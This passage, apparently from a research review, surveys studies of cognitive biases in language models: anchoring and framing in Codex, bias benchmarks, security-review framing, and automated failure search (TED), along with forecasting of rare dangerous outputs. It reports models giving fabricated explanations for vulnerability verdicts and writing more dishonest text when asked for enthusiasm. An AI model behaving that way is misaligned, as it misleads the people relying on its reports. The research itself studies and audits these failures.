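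Thorstad also objects that the anchor functions were relevant. Jacowitz and Kahneman defined an anchor as an arbitrary value, while the anchor functions began with lines from the correct solution. He argues that relying on relevant information isn't a bias, just as it isn't irrational for a house buyer to let the asking price influence an offer. To demonstrate a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models relied on the anchor too much, and he thinks they didn't try to.

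Jones and Steinhardt's results do give some evidence of over-reliance, however. The prompts without an anchor function also supplied the correct opening lines, after the description of the problem. Adding the anchor function therefore only repeated those lines and added some useless ones, yet Codex's accuracy fell. A careful programmer could have used the description and its worked examples, which were still in the prompt, to reject the useless lines. By Thorstad's own test of comparing the model with a person, Codex seems to have relied too much on the anchor.

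Thorstad also argues that a model may reasonably assume its prompt is relevant. Codex and CodeGen were trained mostly on code that wasn't written to mislead, which gave them little basis for treating a prompt as misleading. This explains well why earlier code affects what they write, and it could also explain the framing experiment. But it doesn't justify following the earlier code when the examples in the prompt contradict it, and it doesn't apply to the file-deletion test, where the prompt contained no misleading code.

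Thorstad leaves open that some reported biases may survive this treatment. He lists Jones and Steinhardt's framing effects among the alleged biases that still need examination. When he described an earlier version of his paper for Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, he endorsed accepting that biases supported by good evidence are real and are problems.

### Predicting failures from the training task

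If models make many of these errors because they favor likely text, researchers could predict failures from that tendency without using human psychology. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Embers of Autoregression*. They warned that tests designed for people tend to reveal the properties that models share with people and miss the weaknesses peculiar to models. They started from the task that shapes a language model, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They argued that probability should matter even when the rules allow only one right answer.

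One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows the same mechanical procedure whether or not the message makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In one example with an uncommon cipher, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

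This resembles the availability hypothesis, that Codex answers an unusual request with the solution to a more common one. But McCoy and colleagues checked how common their tasks were and found, for instance, that a shift of 13 places appears over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. Their analysis covered only the first stage of GPT-4's training and left out the second, which trained it to follow instructions.

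Their approach easily explains the repeated framing lines and could explain the reversed arithmetic, but it might not have led anyone to predict the file-deletion error. Programs that check for any of several packages may be more common than programs that check for all of them, but Jones and Steinhardt didn't need to know that to predict the error, because they based their prediction on attribute substitution in people.

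## Applying the approach to newer models, and the work that followed

Repeating these experiments on a current model requires more than one answer per prompt, because many current models generate reasoning before they answer and their developers control some of the settings. Jones and Steinhardt sent each prompt to Codex once, and it wrote a program straight away. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and could not fully observe the developers' instructions to the models or the settings that control randomness.

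The amount of reasoning is also hard to control. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked four models to reason for at most 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (word fragments) and recorded how many they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the smallest one. A tester who recorded only the limits would have missed how little the amount of reasoning changed.

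The questions also need to change, because strong models may already have learned the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had learned so many of the answers to Jhang's trial questions that Jhang ran no formal anchoring tests on either model. Newer models may also have learned HumanEval's problems and solutions, which have been public since 2021, and a planted function would probably disrupt a memorized program less.

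### Human biases in models after GPT-3

Later researchers have mostly tested judgements and decisions, which are easier to score in bulk than programs. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 tests of 30 biases, all set in management. Each test pairs a neutral prompt with a version that should trigger the bias. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the second version, this choice comes after a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

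They gave the tests to 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and scored each pair of answers from −1 to +1, with positive scores for shifts toward the human bias. The average score was +0.41 for framing and +0.39 for anchoring. More capable models were not clearly less biased. Thorstad's objection about relevance also applies here, since a manager might reasonably take a question about 87% as a hint that someone expects a large allocation.

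Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. They scored each answer without comparing it with the answer to a neutral version, so some of the answers counted as biased may be ordinary mistakes. One of their framing examples offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, but a model that converts percentages badly could choose the second without being swayed by the positive wording.

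Models trained to reason were less affected by framing in this study. QwQ-32B avoided the biased answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. Knipper and colleagues found no comparable improvement on the other biases.

Reasoning models also did best in Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In the main test, the researchers asked a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than a given value (the anchor), then asked it for an estimate. They ran every question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. A question counted as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and their medians differed by more than 40% of the distance between the anchors. A second test put an irrelevant number before the question,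 such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. Across both tests, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for a Qwen3 reasoning model to about 61% for the smallest model.

Neither measure records direction, so these percentages don't distinguish answers that moved towards the anchor from answers that moved away. Jones and Steinhardt counted the two separately in their much smaller GPT-3 experiment. Huang and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as a general framework for finding failures, and contrast it with their own work because it mainly measured falls in accuracy. That description leaves out the counts of copied lines and the GPT-3 experiment, which drew on the same 1995 study as Huang and colleagues' work.

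### Biases that run backwards

Kraishan's study, published in October 2026, centers on direction. He took 30 scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and gave them to seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model answered every version ten times at each reasoning setting. He made 12,350 calls but excluded 1,300 because two models kept reasoning when he tried to turn reasoning off.

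His score is the change in the average answer between the neutral and biased versions, divided by the length of the scale. On an 11-option scale, a move from option 4 to option 6 scores 2/10, or +0.2, if people would move in the same direction, and −0.2 if they would move in the opposite direction.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
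| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Four biases were negative in all seven: framing, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). Kraishan classed availability as absent. He concluded that, where biases are reliably reversed, the list of human biases is "the wrong checklist" for auditing models. An auditor who checks only whether a model responds to framing as people do would miss a shift of similar size in the other direction.

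The data support this for one bias at most. Ten answers from each of seven models don't make up for having only five scenarios per bias, because a quirk in one scenario can affect every answer to it. Of the five negative averages, only the one for framing is statistically reliable after correcting for testing six biases.

Some of Kraishan's scores may also have the wrong sign. For most of their tests, Malberg and colleagues subtracted the answer to the biased version from the answer to the neutral one, then multiplied by a direction value of +1 or −1 that comes with the test. Kraishan's formula subtracts in the opposite order and multiplies by the same direction value. Unless he also reversed that value, a human-like shift on these tests would come out negative. Anchoring could still come out positive, because the benchmark's full formula can measure distance from a reference point, such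 as the anchor, and its sign then works differently.

This would explain why framing and loss aversion, which averaged +0.41 and +0.33 in the original benchmark, both became strongly negative while anchoring did not. Kraishan writes that positive scores always indicate bias in the human direction, so he may have made the adjustment, but his paper doesn't mention the change of order. He suggests that his results may differ from the benchmark's because of differences in sampling, scenarios and models. He released his scored data and code, so other researchers can check.

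His results on reasoning are safer because they depend only on the size of each shift, not its direction. The shifts were 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in matched models that answered directly, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so reasoning did not reliably help or hurt. Longer reasoning didn't reliably shrink the shifts either. But only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned substantially longer when the limit was raised, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest setting, so the study didn't test much longer reasoning. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average (*p* = .057).

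Jhang found better evidence that models can show the reverse of a human bias. In a test of hindsight bias, models estimated how likely an outcome was, either before or after learning that it had happened. Those that had learned the outcome were told to set that knowledge aside. People usually give higher estimates once they know the outcome, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower ones, as if they had overcorrected. The differences were mostly a few percentage points. The reversal is an exploratory result because Jhang had planned to test only for higher estimates.

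Jhang also tested anchoring in a way that separates the two explanations left open by the GPT-3 experiments. The prompts described the same number as coming either from a random number generator or from a reliable source. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did, the influence of random numbers was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and 0.04 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Random numbers also had little influence on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Jhang supplied the starting probabilities and the accuracy of a test as numbers, most models combined them almost perfectly, unlike the people who ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

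Even if some biases do shift models in the opposite direction from people, the list of human biases is still useful for choosing what to vary. Kraishan would not have looked at framing without it. A tester should measure shifts in both directions. Kraishan's study resembles the 2022 paper but doesn't cite it. He cites Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz for early evidence on GPT-3. They gave the model classic problems from psychology and published their results in 2023.

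### Judging code and software decisions

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained security vulnerabilities, changing only the text around the code. Their study is closer to the 2022 paper than the experiments above, none of which asked a model to work with code. They cite the 2022 paper as evidence of framing and anchoring in code generation, and again when they introduce their own framing prompts.

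One framing prompt stated that recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms, while the other stated that missing a vulnerability could lead to a serious breach. The anchoring prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The test set contained 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. The table shows how many percentage points more often three commercial models flagged each kind of function when the prompt was alarming rather than reassuring.

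| Model | Framing, vulnerable code | Framing, harmless code | Anchoring, vulnerable code | Anchoring, harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21 | +22 | −9 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14 | +19 | +28 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +20 | +21 | +4 | +5 |

Framing moved all eight models in the expected direction, but anchoring did not move all of them that way, and GPT 5.2 became less likely to flag code that the prompt described as vulnerable. The average gap from each model's detection rate with a neutral prompt was 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for anchoring.

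In almost every case, false alarms rose about as much as correct detections. The alarming prompts made models more likely to report a problem but no better at finding one. Shahriar and colleagues also read the models' explanations, which serve much the same purpose as the indicators in the 2022 experiments. In one condition, GPT 5.2 correctly changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine functions, but it identified the real flaw in only two. For five of the others, the problem it named was clearly wrong.

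Some of this may be a sensible response to the prompt. The two framing statements emphasize different harms, and a human reviewer told that false alarms cause delays might reasonably flag fewer doubtful cases. Shahriar and colleagues reply that reassuring text can't remove a flaw from the code, yet it led models to pass code they had correctly flagged under a neutral prompt. Missing those flaws harms the user, but any reviewer who requires more evidence before flagging code will also miss more flaws. The invented explanations are stronger evidence that the models were not examining the code more carefully.

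*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) does not cite the 2022 paper but has a similar design. It uses 2,368 pairs of two-option software dilemmas. The versions in a pair differ only in a biasing remark, such as a mention that one option worked before, and a logic program confirms that both have the same correct answer. This addresses Kahneman's concern about whether two versions are the same problem.

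Across six inexpensive models, the remark changed the decision in about 12.9% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the figure to 16.1%. Asking them to state the relevant engineering practices first, along with a warning about bias, lowered it to 6.3%, roughly half the original rate. That instruction may have worked better than a general request to reason because it gives a model something to check the remark against.

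The same researchers looked for similar remarks in real conversations between programmers and ChatGPT, and confirmed explicit ones in 97 of 5,269 coding prompts (1.84%). This is a lower bound, because they checked by hand only the prompts that another model had picked out.

### From human guesses to automated search

In their later work, Jones and Steinhardt started from the models themselves rather than from human biases. In 2023 they and other co-authors published a method for auditing language models by discrete optimization, in which a program searches for text that makes a model produce a chosen kind of output. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems*, written with Shengbang Tong the same year, they looked for pairs of texts with different meanings that CLIP, a model linking text and images, represented in the same way.

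*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) applied a similar idea to instructions such as "be enthusiastic". Its method, the thesaurus error detector (TED), looks for pairs of words that affect a model's writing in similar ways even though people expect them not to.

TED first works out what a word does to the model. The model writes an article about cats and is told to make it enthusiastic. TED then asks how the internal representation of the plain request, "write an article about cats", would have to change to make that enthusiastic article more likely. The answer is a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction of the change:

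```
effect of "enthusiastic" =
    gradient of log P(enthusiastic article | plain request)
```

TED averages this over 100 requests and repeats it for other words. If the gradients for two words point in nearly the same direction, TED lists the words as having similar effects. Human annotators then judge whether they would expect one word to bring about the other. Three people rated each pair, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. The annotators rated only the pairs that TED had marked as very similar or very different, which came to 1,260 of a possible 27,084.

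The last step is to test the mismatches on actual writing. When asked for enthusiastic text, Llama 3 8B wrote text that was more dishonest than its ordinary text 97% of the time. Of the pairs that TED found for Llama 3 in this kind of test, 23% produced the unexpected effect more than 90% of the time. None of the pairs that the researchers chose using human expectations alone did so. Because the comparison is with the model's ordinary text, a "more dishonest" article may contain only mild exaggeration.

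With TED, nobody had to guess beforehand that enthusiasm would lead to dishonesty, whereas the file-deletion test began with a guess about simplified conditions. People still supplied TED's vocabulary and decided which effects were unwelcome. TED also requires access to a model's internal calculations, which Jones and Steinhardt did not have for Codex. Jones and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for its finding that models overreact to unimportant parts of instructions, not as the source of their method.

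Jones later moved to Anthropic and worked on predicting how often failures will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Steinhardt did not co-author, starts from the fact that a test may use a thousand prompts while a popular model receives billions. If each prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 prompts will probably find none, but the chance of at least one over 100,000 prompts is about 63%.

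Their method estimates the probability *p*, however small, that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. It converts each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When the method used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological advice were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

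The forecast depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and its line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can make it inaccurate. It also requires somebody to have already identified the behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so a developer would still need human analogies, TED or some other source of hypotheses to decide which behaviours to forecast.
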